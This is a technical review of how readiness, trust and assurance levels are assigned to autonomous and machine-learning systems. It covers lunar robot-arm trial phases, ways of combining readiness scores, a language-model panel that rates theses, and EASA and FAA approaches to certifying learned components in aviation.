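Phase II begins when the main mission is over. The software takes control and a person monitors it. The delay limits how much protection that person provides, so protection against fast mistakes has to be on board. If the arm were moving at five centimetres a second, it would travel another 10 to 15 centimetres before an operator's reaction could take effect.

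The comparison between phases will also be weak with the planned minimum of ten trials per task. Suppose the human succeeds ten times out of ten and the autonomy eight. If the human and the autonomy were equally good and the two failures fell at random among the 20 trials, both failures would land in the autonomy's ten about 24% of the time. The autonomy would have to fail four times before that probability dropped below 5%. The team could easily miss a real difference, although a detailed comparison of the arm's movements might reveal it.

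Dickinson and colleagues allow fewer than ten trials for certain algorithm-based tasks because time and equipment are limited. That may be unavoidable within a lunar day, but these are probably the tasks where the autonomy most needs trials.

Phase III assumes that the arm is already certified for the original worksite. The team will then add an obstacle, perhaps a pile of soil, and repeat any tasks the obstacle affects. Digging beside the pile would need new trials, but opening the gripper might not. Moving a robot to another site, or bringing in a habitat or astronauts, would also prompt a review of which tasks to repeat.

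This is a practical approach to recertification, but it depends on what counts as the same environment. Dickinson and colleagues include lighting among the conditions that must stay fixed. On the Moon, shadows move as the Sun does, so under a strict reading the certificate would lapse almost immediately. It would be better to certify the arm for a stated range of sun angles, as in an operational design domain, and to spread the trials across that range.

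### Measured or assigned trust

The trust levels assigned to the phases do not fit the levels' definitions well. Ground testing ends at trust level 4, where a tester has accepted the system under several conditions, yet phase I can start at level 1. Moving the arm to the Moon and having a person operate it would not normally make a tester withdraw their laboratory acceptance of its software.

Dickinson and colleagues say phase I involves "minimal trust" because humans run the operations, and they rate phase II at only levels 5 to 6 because humans still have to monitor. They seem to assign levels by how much authority the autonomy has, whereas Hobbs and colleagues define trust levels by who has accepted the system and where. An operator who supervised the arm on the Moon in phase II and found its performance acceptable and understandable would meet Hobbs and colleagues' definition of level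 7. Operators who practised with the simulator in phase 0 could already have reached level 5.

Dickinson and colleagues make the same substitution when they translate other scales into trust levels. They match a car with no driving automation, SAE level 0, to trust level 4, and a fully self-driving car, SAE level 5, to trust level 9. They say the match is inexact. Under their mapping, though, a fully self-driving car that existed only in simulation would receive the highest trust level before anyone had used it. Hobbs and colleagues had warned that autonomy levels and readiness levels measure different things. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025), a review of such schemes, quotes the warning.

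The method therefore assigns a pair of numbers to each phase instead of measuring trust. No exit criterion requires the team to ask operators what they think or observe what they do when they have a choice. The arm could finish phase III at trust level 7 or 8 even if its operators would still prefer to control it by hand.

Operators do rely on a system when they give up an approval point. Hobbs and colleagues describe field trials in Chile's Atacama Desert in which a European Space Agency rover performed as expected for several days, and the operations team switched to giving it higher-level tasks. A record of such choices would be good evidence of trust, provided that the operators were free to refuse. Before removing each approval, the lunar team could ask operators whether they would remove it themselves and record their answers, which would take little effort.

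A different problem with the readiness half of each pair is that Dickinson and colleagues use ordinary TRL numbers instead of the STAR capability levels, so they do not rate assurance, context, implementation and operations separately. Phases I and II both receive readiness levels 6 to 8, so a reader cannot tell from the ratings what the team has learned between them. Phase I also combines fairly high readiness with low trust, which the STAR diagram labels underconfidence. That seems a reasonable place to begin, since nobody has yet seen the system work on the Moon.

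### The record of use

No published study appears to have rated a real system on both STAR axes. Dickinson and colleagues come closest, but they rate the phases of a method, and the mission they apply it to has not flown.

The Air Force's STARS programme was an obvious candidate, since it shared four authors with the STAR Levels and built an interface for the people who would supervise its networks. An operator enters preferences, such as saving time or fuel, and the interface shows several courses of action with their predicted paths, each from a different trained controller. The operator can select one, substitute a manual plan or override the network later with scripted commands.

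Other features are intended to make the system understandable. A timeline is meant to show when the safety monitor intervened and why, and help cards explain each safety rule with a diagram. The team had also hoped to let operators change the importance of different goals while a network was running, but the technique was not mature enough, so operators choose among networks trained in advance.

The team developed the interface with members of the Space Force and connected it to the networks, the monitor and the laboratory's drones. But *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* does not assess whether the interface helps operators or where the technology belongs on a trusted autonomy readiness scale, leaving both to future work. The team was planning a study with experienced spacecraft operators. The interface is evidence of careful design, but operators' trust in it will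 remain unknown until such a study has results.

Later work has filled the gap only on the technical side. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues recommend human-in-the-loop tests to evaluate interfaces, measure workload and familiarise operators with a system's limits. Their account of the Sun-avoiding satellite reports no such tests and gives no trust level. The Air Force Research Laboratory announced in July 2026 that a neural network had controlled a satellite in orbit, perhaps on the same flight. Kuper's *US Air Force demonstrates AI control of satellite in orbit* quotes one of the laboratory's scientists as saying the team took the model "from the lab directly to orbit", but does not report how operators judged it.

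*Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) proposes six phases for building trust in a learned agent on a small satellite. One of the first steps after training is to feed the agent telemetry from an earlier, similar satellite, so that operators can judge its responses before it controls anything. Replaying recorded data is a weak test of a controller, but it takes little effort and involves operators early. The paper also describes a planned mission, DORRE, in which autonomous agents and student teams would respond to identical events. This would allow a direct comparison, though student teams are not a substitute for experienced operators.

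In *Adapting a Trusted AI Framework to Space Mission Autonomy*, the Aerospace Corporation and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory applied an existing framework to two of the laboratory's projects and estimated how much trust each mission would require, given how critical it was and who its key stakeholders were. The STAR Levels do not specify how much trust a mission requires, so a programme using them would have to set the required level itself. Trust level 6 might be plenty for software that chooses which rocks to photograph but far too little for software that docks with a crewed station.

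## Combining several readiness scores into one decision

A programme that has set a required level of trust still has to weigh it against everything else it has measured. The scores may disagree, and someone eventually has to approve or refuse a flight.

Decision-makers can judge the scores side by side, an approach that suits the two STAR axes. They can also require a minimum score on every scale, or combine the scores into one number, usually some kind of average. The same system can pass or fail depending on the method.

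### Browne's five criteria

Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024) modified the TRL scale for national security in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*. Their AI Readiness Level uses five criteria, and Browne and Bailey (2025) explained in more detail how to judge them.

| Criterion | What it covers | Evidence an assessor might use |
|---|---|---|
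| Alignment | Whether the system keeps to its commanders' goals, the law and the rules of engagement | Staged attempts to provoke forbidden actions; expert review of its decisions |
| Justified confidence | Whether test results give good reason to rely on it | Error rates over many scenarios, including hostile ones |
| Governance | Whether the organisation can control it throughout its life | Independent audits, version records, a way to shut it down, contract rights to inspect and update the model |
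| Data readiness | Whether the training and test data represent the mission | Statistics on coverage; tests on real data |
| Human readiness | Whether people are prepared to use it properly | Share of operators qualified, results of exercises, surveys of what operators understand |

A system should meet a minimum standard on each criterion before full deployment. Browne and Bailey give no figures for these minimums because the acceptable risk depends on the job. A 5% error rate might be tolerable in a system that only makes recommendations, but not in one that controls a lethal weapon. Browne and Bailey would prefer an independent team to do the scoring, since developers tend to be optimistic.

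Browne and Bailey would also sometimes let a system deploy with one criterion only partly met, if the need is urgent and commanders know about the shortfall. They would be stricter about a low score on criteria such as alignment or confidence. Some flexibility is probably unavoidable in a war, but the people running an urgent programme are also the most tempted to call a serious gap minor.

Browne and colleagues applied their framework to hypothetical systems and found that many with high TRLs fell short on the new criteria. According to Vasquez and colleagues, some systems at TRL 9 scored as low as 1 on Browne's scale. This demonstrates that the two scales measure different things, but not how often real systems have such gaps, because the systems were invented.

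Vasquez and colleagues also report that Browne and colleagues interviewed defence experts, who considered the TRL scale ineffective for AI. Their summary doesn't give the number of experts or connect them with the scores, and the 2025 article reports no interviews or system scores. The interviews, as summarised, are evidence that experts were dissatisfied with the old scale, but not that independent experts would give the same system the same scores on the new one.

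### One network, three verdicts

Suppose a programme scores the hypothetical docking network from 1 to 9 on each of Browne's criteria, with 6 as the pass mark. (The scores and the pass mark are invented.) The network learned from simulated approaches that included few partial shadows, so it scores only 4 on data readiness. A rival network scores 6 on every criterion.

| Criterion | Docking network | Rival |
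|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 7 | 6 |
| Justified confidence | 6 | 6 |
| Governance | 8 | 6 |
| Data readiness | 4 | 6 |
| Human readiness | 7 | 6 |
| Lowest score | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 6.4 | 6.0 |

The docking network stays on the ground until its developers have better data if the programme requires at least 6 on every criterion, but it flies, and even ranks above its rival, if the programme requires only an average of 6. A panel that looks at the five scores separately might allow flights only in full sun, with an operator approving each phase. Neither rule could produce that conditional approval, although a more cautious panel might refuse the flight.

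### Why averaging levels is unsound

Readiness levels are ordinal. Like finishing positions in a race, they give an order but not the size of the gaps. Nothing establishes that the step from level 4 to level 5 is as large as the step from level 8 to level 9. Bakke and Haskins (2018) contrast readiness levels, which mark technical milestones, with metres, which have fixed relations to one another.

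Averaging is valid only if those steps are equal. In the example, the docking network's two extra points for governance cancel its two missing points for data.

Suppose the programme had instead numbered its levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 15, 16, 17, 18 and 19 because it considered getting past level 4 by far the hardest step. The order and definitions of the levels would be unchanged. But the docking network would now score 17, 16, 18, 4 and 17, for an average of 14.4, while its rival would average 16. The ranking by average would reverse although neither network had changed. Ranking them by their lowest scores, 4 and 16, would still give the same order as it did under the original numbering.

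Even if the steps between levels were equal, averaging the scores would let a strength offset an unrelated weakness. Excellent version records, for example, won't help the network see a docking port in shadow. Averaging can also count the same strength twice when criteria overlap. Browne and Bailey consider people under human readiness and the joint performance of people and AI under justified confidence, so well-trained operators could raise both scores.

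### Integration readiness levels

A TRL describes one technology at a time, so a system made entirely of mature parts may still fail where they connect. Defence engineers debated this problem in hardware well before anyone raised it for AI. *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. Two independently evaluated technologies used different units, one metric and the other English, which contributed to the loss of the spacecraft.

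To fix this, they added a second scale, the integration readiness level, which rates the connections between technologies. At level 1, engineers have identified an interface between two technologies. At level 3, the technologies can exchange data that both can interpret, and at level 6, they can translate it and label its units. At level 9, the integration has worked in a real mission.

Sauser and colleagues say that this scale would have highlighted the low integration maturity in case studies that included the orbiter. However, they had helped to develop the scale and already knew what had gone wrong. Their analysis shows that the scale can describe such faults, but not that it would help find them in advance.

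They then combined both kinds of level into a system readiness level. For technology i, with TRLs and integration levels divided by 9 so that they run up to 1, the formula is

SRLᵢ = (1/nᵢ) × Σⱼ (IRLᵢⱼ × TRLⱼ)

Here IRLᵢⱼ is the integration level between technologies i and j, and nᵢ is the number of technologies that i connects to, counting itself. A technology's integration with itself counts as 1, and an absent connection counts as 0. The score for the whole system is the average of all the SRLᵢ.

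Sauser and colleagues tried this on a planned naval system of twenty technologies, including unmanned vehicles and sensors, using illustrative levels. The system scored 0.76, which put it in the development and demonstration phase (0.60 to 0.79). One technology at TRL 9 had two connections at only level 5, so its own score was 0.58, a phase behind the system. This lag is visible in the list of individual scores but not in the overall score.

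The system score can hide bigger problems in the same way. A system might have four technologies at TRL 9, all connected to one another, with five of the six connections at level 9 and one at level 1. The two technologies joined by the level 1 connection score 0.78 each and the other two score 1, so the system scores 0.89. That falls in the range for production (0.80 to 0.89), although two of the technologies can't yet exchange usable data.

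Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, criticised the method using an example system with three parts at TRLs 9, 6 and 6. The first two parts are connected at integration level 1, the last two at level 7, and the first and third are not connected. The formula gives the system a score of 0.52. Kujawski would instead report the lowest TRL and the lowest integration level as a pair, (6, 1), which makes the bad connection obvious. Adding a perfect connection between the first and third parts raises the third part's score to 0.73, above the 0.67 (6/9) that its own TRL would allow, because the formula also counts the first part's higher TRL.

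Sauser and colleagues acknowledge the ordinal problem as a core limitation and compare their method to a student's grade point average, which also turns ordinal grades into numbers. Kujawski replies that a grade average doesn't multiply grades together, and that progress on a sensor bears no relation to progress on a power system. Kujawski also calls the matrix operations "meaningless" in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013). The grade comparison also seems weak because a student can graduate with a poor mark in one subject, while a single unusable connection may cause the loss of a spacecraft.

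Sauser told Kujawski by email that the method was working well for all the team's customers. The 2009 paper also warns against judging a system by the overall number alone. But later engineers have remained doubtful. Popovich (2025) notes in *The TRA Tool* that the definitions of the system levels don't always match the mathematics. The integration levels have also changed, and level 6 in Popovich's version requires tests in a relevant end-to-end environment and doesn't mention units.

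The National Academies' *Integration Readiness Levels* (2024) records a workshop that the US Army requested because it was considering whether to use the scale formally. Steven Hirshorn of NASA didn't find an equation practical or useful. Jane Pinelis, one of the organisers, thought a single equation could be dangerous because the right weights differ between missions. Scott Fisher, whose company integrated the Pentagon's AI project Maven, said the generic levels didn't help at all with AI. Xavier Lugo, another speaker on AI, said that "an 8 in hardware doesn't mean the same in AI". These were the individual opinions of people who would have had to use the scale.

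### The Unified AI Readiness Level

Lugo's remark is also a problem for minimum rules. Taking the lowest of several scores requires a 6 on one scale to be comparable with a 6 on another, even though it doesn't require equal steps. Kujawski's pair avoids this problem by keeping the two minimums separate. Vasquez and colleagues avoid it by using one main scale and treating everything else as a limit on it.

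Their Unified AI Readiness Level starts from an evidence level of 1 to 9, which depends on the most realistic setting in which the system has demonstrably worked. The final level is

level = min(evidence level, c₁, …, c₆, regulatory limit)

The six caps, c₁ to c₆, cover the specification, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge and the algorithm. Each cap is 9 if there is no known gap, and otherwise 6 or 4, depending on the gap's severity. The regulatory limit is 7 for an uncertified system in a regulated field, and 9 otherwise. The principle is the same as that of the weakest-part rule for machine learning systems.

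If the docking network has flown as a prototype, its evidence level is 7, but the cap for a serious gap in data quality would lower its final level to 4. Vasquez and colleagues had to choose the values 6 and 4, and a different choice would have changed the result.

The rule for missing information is more troubling. A cap applies only if the project's own description states the gap, and anything the description doesn't mention counts as 9. If the developers report that their images include too few shadows, the network gets a 4. If they never check, or check and say nothing, it gets a 7. This is reasonable for rating short descriptions, which leave out much, because it keeps a classifier from inferring faults that aren't stated. In a decision about flight, it would favor the less careful team, so a safety panel should treat missing evidence as a gap.

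None of the six caps concerns operators either. A network that its operators distrust or misunderstand could reach level 9 on the unified scale, but Browne's human readiness criterion should stop it.

### Ten theses and no answer key

Vasquez and colleagues built an automatic classifier for their scale out of language models. One model sets the evidence level, and six others each look for gaps in one area. Program code then takes the minimum. A "chief" model reviews the result and can lower but not raise it.

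They tested it on ten master's and doctoral theses from one institute in Mexico and compared it with a single model that assigned each thesis a level directly from its text.

| Scale | Method | Mean level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRL | Single model | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| TRL as adapted for AI by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues | Single model | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Unified AI Readiness Level | Single model | 4.7 | 3–5 |
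| Unified AI Readiness Level | Panel of models | 4.5 | 3–5 |

These means average ordinal levels, so the counts are safer to interpret. The adapted TRL scale gave a higher level than the original on nine of the ten theses, and put six of them at level 7. One of those six reported reconstructing a single physical object with a real camera. The model rated it 7 even though it flagged that one object was thin evidence of generality.

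On the unified scale, the panel's ratings matched the single model's on eight theses and were one level lower on the other two. In one of those two, on detecting tomatoes, the author had written that the real validation images were unbalanced between classes. The single model overlooked this, but the model responsible for data quality detected it and capped the thesis at 4.

The choice of scale therefore made much more difference than the use of a panel. But no experts had rated the theses, so the test can't show which level was right for any of them. Vasquez and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue only that the 7s look inflated because student projects are unlikely to have reached an operational setting. That seems fair, but a low score isn't necessarily accurate, and a method that can only lower levels will look good on any collection of immature projects.

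The panel is also less independent than a human one, because the same model, Qwen3 32B, played every role. If the model misjudges a kind of evidence, all eight roles may make the same mistake. The chief never lowered a recommendation, so the test provides little evidence of whether that last review is useful. A panel rating took about 131 seconds, compared with 22 for the single model, but the extra time is worthwhile if the quoted evidence saves a human reviewer some reading.

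### What the lowest score hides

A network that scored 4 on all five of Browne's criteria would have the same minimum as the docking network. A manager who saw only the minimum couldn't tell that the docking network needs better training data while the other network needs almost everything. The minimum also wouldn't change if the other network's team raised four of its five scores from 4 to 8. Sauser and colleagues similarly object that looking only at the lowest score loses sight of technologies that are ahead of the rest.

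Popovich considers both the lowest level and the average too simple for a complex system. The software in *The TRA Tool* still calculates both, but it lists the technologies at the lowest level, so an engineer can see where the problem is. Kujawski also suggests using a table to show how many technologies and connections are at each level, which requires no software.

Minimum rules are also sensitive to mistakes in scoring. Suppose a network truly deserves a 6 on all five criteria, and an assessor has a 20% chance of scoring each one too low, independently of the others. The chance that at least one score falls below the pass mark is

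1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

With ten criteria it would be about 89%. Adding criteria therefore makes the test harder to pass even when the system has no new faults. The one real advantage of an average is that errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. A programme with a strict minimum should probably have a second assessor check any score that would by itself stop a system.

### How far raters agree

The 20% in that example is a guess, because there is little published evidence on how consistently people assign these levels. Raters using a checklist version of the TRL scale for health and social research had an intraclass correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). But the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 0.98, and a checklist written for one field may not work as well in another. Townes (2025), in *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, ran a pilot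 study of whether raters agree with one another and with their own earlier ratings. Researchers are still working out how to do such studies.

Vasquez and colleagues cite a comparison between experts and a conversational assistant built on language models. The assistant matched the experts exactly on four of eight prototypes and came within one level on three more. A one-level error on a nine-point scale would have little effect on a correlation, but with a pass mark of 6, scoring a prototype 5 instead of 6 turns a pass into a fail.

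No comparable figures seem to exist for Browne's five criteria or for either STAR axis. Agreement will probably be worse on alignment and human readiness than on ordinary TRLs, because Browne and Bailey call alignment partly a normative judgement and say human readiness can be subjective.

### Leaving the scores apart

When scores are this uncertain, there is a good case for presenting them separately and letting people argue about them. *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) treats human readiness this way, as an adjunct to the TRL. At the National Academies workshop, Hirshorn advised decision-makers to use a TRL to describe risk, not simply as a gate. He also recommended a separate estimate of how hard the next step will be, which the TRL doesn't show. For example, a panel would want to know whether raising the docking network's data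 score from 4 would take a month of simulation or a year of flights.

The drawback is that a panel can persuade itself to overlook a low score. James Thomsen, another of the organisers, said the Department of Defense uses TRLs as an "up-down vote" on whether a programme proceeds, with money and careers at stake. People with that much at stake may find reasons why a 4 doesn't matter in a particular case. Vasquez and colleagues saw something similar in their early trials, where a single language model gave more weight to impressive results than to a gap openly acknowledged in the text.

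Before any scores come in, a programme can limit this by setting a few minimums for the failures it could never accept and leaving the rest to the panel. For the docking network, one minimum might cover evidence that it won't collide with a crewed station. The panel could still use its judgement about a shortage of shadow images, as long as it writes down the conditions under which the network may fly.

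## Staged assurance in aviation, road vehicles and defence

Aviation regulators already set minimums for how rigorous the evidence for an aircraft system must be, based on what would happen if it failed. Before a system can be approved, engineers assess the effects of a failure and assign a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

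Unlike a readiness level, an assurance level doesn't rise as the product matures. A computer that moves an airliner's control surfaces needs level A evidence from the start of its design and throughout its time in service.

### Limits by severity

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment, published guidance in March 2024 on which learned components it would consider at first.

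| Assurance level | Effect of a failure | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| B | Hazardous | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| C | Major | Accepted | Not accepted |
| D | Minor | Accepted | Accepted |

Supervised learning uses labelled examples, such as photographs in which somebody has marked the runway. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA left reinforcement learning, the method behind the docking network, for a later edition.

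EASA set these limits because the industry had little operating experience with learned components and nobody had yet worked out how to meet some of the objectives at the highest levels. It plans to revisit the limits as experience accumulates. Until then, a network with a TRL of 9 and years of successful service elsewhere could still be ineligible for a level A function.

EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of items inside a learned component. In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes justify a lower level for one part because another part protects against its failure. Run time assurance works on the same principle, with a monitor protecting against the network's failure. Under EASA's initial rule, an applicant who built the monitor into the same component as the network presumably couldn't use it to lower the network's level.

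### Levels of authority

EASA separately classifies applications by how much authority people give them. It added level 0 to the scheme after the 2024 guidance and described the extended version to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). EASA doesn't certify spacecraft, but the docking network can illustrate each level.

| Level | Division of work | What the docking network might do |
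|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system processes information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sort stored telemetry |
| 1A | The system adds to what the user perceives | Outline the docking port on the operator's screen |
| 1B | The system helps the user choose, and the user acts | Suggest a path that the operator then flies |
| 2A | The system acts within a fixed division of tasks, and the user can override it | Fly one phase while the operator watches |
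| 2B | The system and user pursue a shared goal and can reassign tasks as they go | Take over speed control while the operator corrects the alignment |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person safeguards it remotely | Fly the whole approach with an operator monitoring from afar |
| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision | Fly the whole approach with nobody watching |

EASA's scheme could class the same software as level 1B in one cockpit and 2A in another, and the class helps determine which objectives the applicant has to meet. The STAR Levels don't record this difference between the two uses.

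EASA based the order of the levels on how companies planned to introduce the technology, starting with assistance and ending with autonomy. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, reports that EASA anticipated pilot assistance and human-AI teaming this decade, and fully autonomous airliners around 2050. But the head of training at a Spanish flight school, quoted in Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, says EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035. These accounts may differ because one refers to first trials and the other to formal approval.

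### Learning assurance, step by step

Aviation software standards assume that engineers write down what a program must do, then trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains why this doesn't work for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that people can't match to individual requirements.

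Code coverage, a standard measure of test quality, also fails for neural networks. It measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, which helps testers of ordinary software find branches they forgot to test. But every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

EASA therefore introduced learning assurance, which requires the applicant to show, with adequate confidence, that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must also meet its requirements and perform well on new data.

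Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from requirements to individual parts and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, making a W. The steps below combine EASA's objectives with a draft joint industry standard, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them.

| Step | What the team does | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Defines the component's function, structure and operating conditions | Requirements that are correct, complete and suited to the purpose |
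| Data | Collects and labels data, then divides it into training, validation and test sets | Checks for gaps, bias, inaccuracy and wrong labels |
| Training | Builds and optimises the model offline | Records that trace each version to its data and settings |
| Model verification | Tests the model on independent data | Performance figures, limits on error with new data, and resistance to noise |
| Implementation | Converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer | Proof that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour |
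| Integration | Tests the component within the whole system | Agreement with the trained model and with the system's safety requirements |

Everything after the first step depends on the stated operating conditions. If the team forgets to include low sun, the training and test data may both lack it, so verification won't reveal the gap.

One of the verification objectives is to put a number on how much worse the model might do on new data than it did in testing. A textbook result called Hoeffding's inequality supplies one such limit. Suppose a model has an error rate of r on n independent test cases that the team did not use to develop it. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error rate is no higher than

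r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 test images, a measured error rate of 1% and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the limit is about 2.2%. A million images would lower it to about 1.1%. Like the zero-failure calculation for docking trials, the result holds only if the cases met in service resemble the test cases. It also limits only the average error, so a model can meet the limit and still fail nearly every time in a rare condition.

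The implementation step deals with the possibility that a network will behave slightly differently on the aircraft than it did in testing, a problem that readiness scales mostly ignore. This can happen because developers train networks on powerful computers, using tools that may be unsuitable for safety-critical equipment, and the aircraft's computer has far less capacity.

If a manufacturer later changes the computer or the development tools, it has to analyse which objectives the change affects and reassess them. This is less drastic than a switchback, but it relies on correctly judging what the change could affect. EASA also told Halldale that its proposed rules don't permit certified systems to learn during operation. Developers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process.

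Applicants know what they have to demonstrate better than how to demonstrate it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that regulators have issued no guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting some of EASA's objectives. Until they do, two applicants could choose quite different methods for the same objective, and EASA would have to judge each on its merits. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to look for concrete methods, and has published the project's final report.

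### What pilots have to understand

EASA requires explanations for two audiences. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need to examine the model's internal workings. Pilots and air traffic controllers need information they can understand and use in the time available. For example, a map of a network's internal activity might help an investigator find a fault but would be of little use to a pilot on final approach.

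The pilots' version is close to understandability in the STAR Levels, but here the applicant must provide the explanation and the authority judges whether it is good enough. On the trust scale, the operators' judgement determines the level.

EASA recognises that people may trust a system too much or too little, and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions. This would have been worth asking about the space station's robotics software, because its frequent requests for approval made complacency more likely.

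Regulators consider pilots' acceptance mainly when they consult on the rules. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems nobody can understand or trace are unsuitable for safety-critical work. EASA also surveyed aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. According to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*, the average acceptance score was 4.4 out of 7, about two thirds of respondents had reservations, and they rejected one scenario outright.

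Such results may affect which uses EASA allows, but they are weak evidence about any particular product because the respondents were imagining systems they had never used. The trust scale's method is better here because its higher levels require a judgement from someone who has seen the system perform.

### The American route

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its approach in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The agency starts from existing aviation rules and plans to replace them only where they prove inadequate. It would begin with low-risk uses of AI and apply what it learns to its methods for riskier ones. Weitering notes that the FAA, unlike EASA, gives no dates for AI's adoption.

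The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which adapts in use, and wants different methods for each. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA will approve fixed models first. This matches EASA's position and suits both agencies, because they need to know exactly what they are approving.

The two agencies differ more over how to describe the human's role. FAA policy is to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, never as a copilot, because calling it a colleague blurs who is responsible. EASA writes of human-AI teaming and shared situation awareness, though it adds that AI systems don't really have awareness and that it uses the phrase for readability. The FAA's caution seems sensible, because a pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague may expect it to hesitate or ask for help when it fails, as a person would, when it might instead continue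 with a wrong answer without warning.

The FAA also wants pilots to understand well how automation works and malfunctions. It would handle this under its existing human factors rules unless using AI creates a new risk. Both agencies therefore consider operators' understanding, but neither asks for anything like a trust readiness level.

The clearest example of the American approach is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of a method that needed much more computing power. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function needed only level D assurance, and Collins chose it as a low-risk trial.

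According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins gave the FAA a paper covering the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, its usual tool for novel questions.

Bezzecchi and colleagues think this shows that existing processes can certify machine learning. That slightly overstates the result, because the issue paper settles how Collins may show compliance, which comes before certification. Cofer also works for Collins. The case was also easy, because the older algorithm presumably provided correct answers to compare with the network's, and nobody has such an algorithm for recognising a person on a runway.

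In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and supply evidence.

| Characteristic | What the applicant has to establish |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected answers in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its stated operating conditions |
| Expected error | How large its errors are likely to be in use |
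| Confidence | How good its outputs are, as a statistical estimate |
| Sensitivity | How much a small change in the input alters the output |
| Data completeness | Whether the data covers all valid inputs |

All six concern the finished model and its data, not how carefully the developers worked. Readiness scales mix these two kinds of evidence. On the machine learning scale, for example, passing a gate may require version control and test coverage as well as performance. The FAA's preference for the first kind is appealing because a careful team can still produce a bad network. But when a network has too many possible inputs to test, a record of careful work with good data may be some of the best evidence available.

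### Rules still in draft

As of December 2026, neither agency appears to have binding, detailed rules for certifying learned components. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA told Halldale that it would connect the general framework to existing aviation rules.

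In June 2026 the agency also released a draft third edition of its guidance, open for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) said the draft would cover reinforcement learning and level 3 systems, so the guidance would apply to a network like the docking controller for the first time.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the draft's opening chapters, EASA proposes that an AI system which demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance requirement one level lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. If the proposal is adopted, evidence of a system's benefits would affect how much proof of safety it needs. Manufacturers would then have a strong incentive to estimate those benefits optimistically, so someone independent would need to check the calculation.

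EASA already applies its guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions, so companies don't have to wait for the final rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's summary of its work in September 2026 mentions none.

The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts in late September 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government research report published in June, still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, although the research ended in 2024.

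The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Manufacturers hope its standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, will spare them from certifying the same product in two different ways. In mid-2025 EUROCAE aimed to publish it by the end of that year. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The committee doesn't expect to finish its analysis of reinforcement learning until the middle of 2027.

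The finished standard will at first cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA also worries that the draft focuses on the development process and pays too little attention to the resulting model. The two agencies may therefore still disagree after the standard is published.

### Readiness levels for automated driving

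A car can be assigned a readiness level without an international standard. In *Adapting the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) Framework to Automated Vehicle Development*, Swaminathan, Wishart and colleagues (2025) propose a version of NASA's scale for automated vehicles. They want developers, regulators and the public to agree on how far a vehicle has progressed and what must happen before it advances.

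They join the scale to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To move up a level, the developer has to argue that the vehicle has met the requirements for that level. The requirements fall under three headings:

- **Safety management** covers how the organisation identifies and reduces risks.
- **Design methods** cover the quality of the engineering.
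- **Testing** covers the vehicle and its subsystems.

The scale ends with the vehicle on public roads within its operational design domain.

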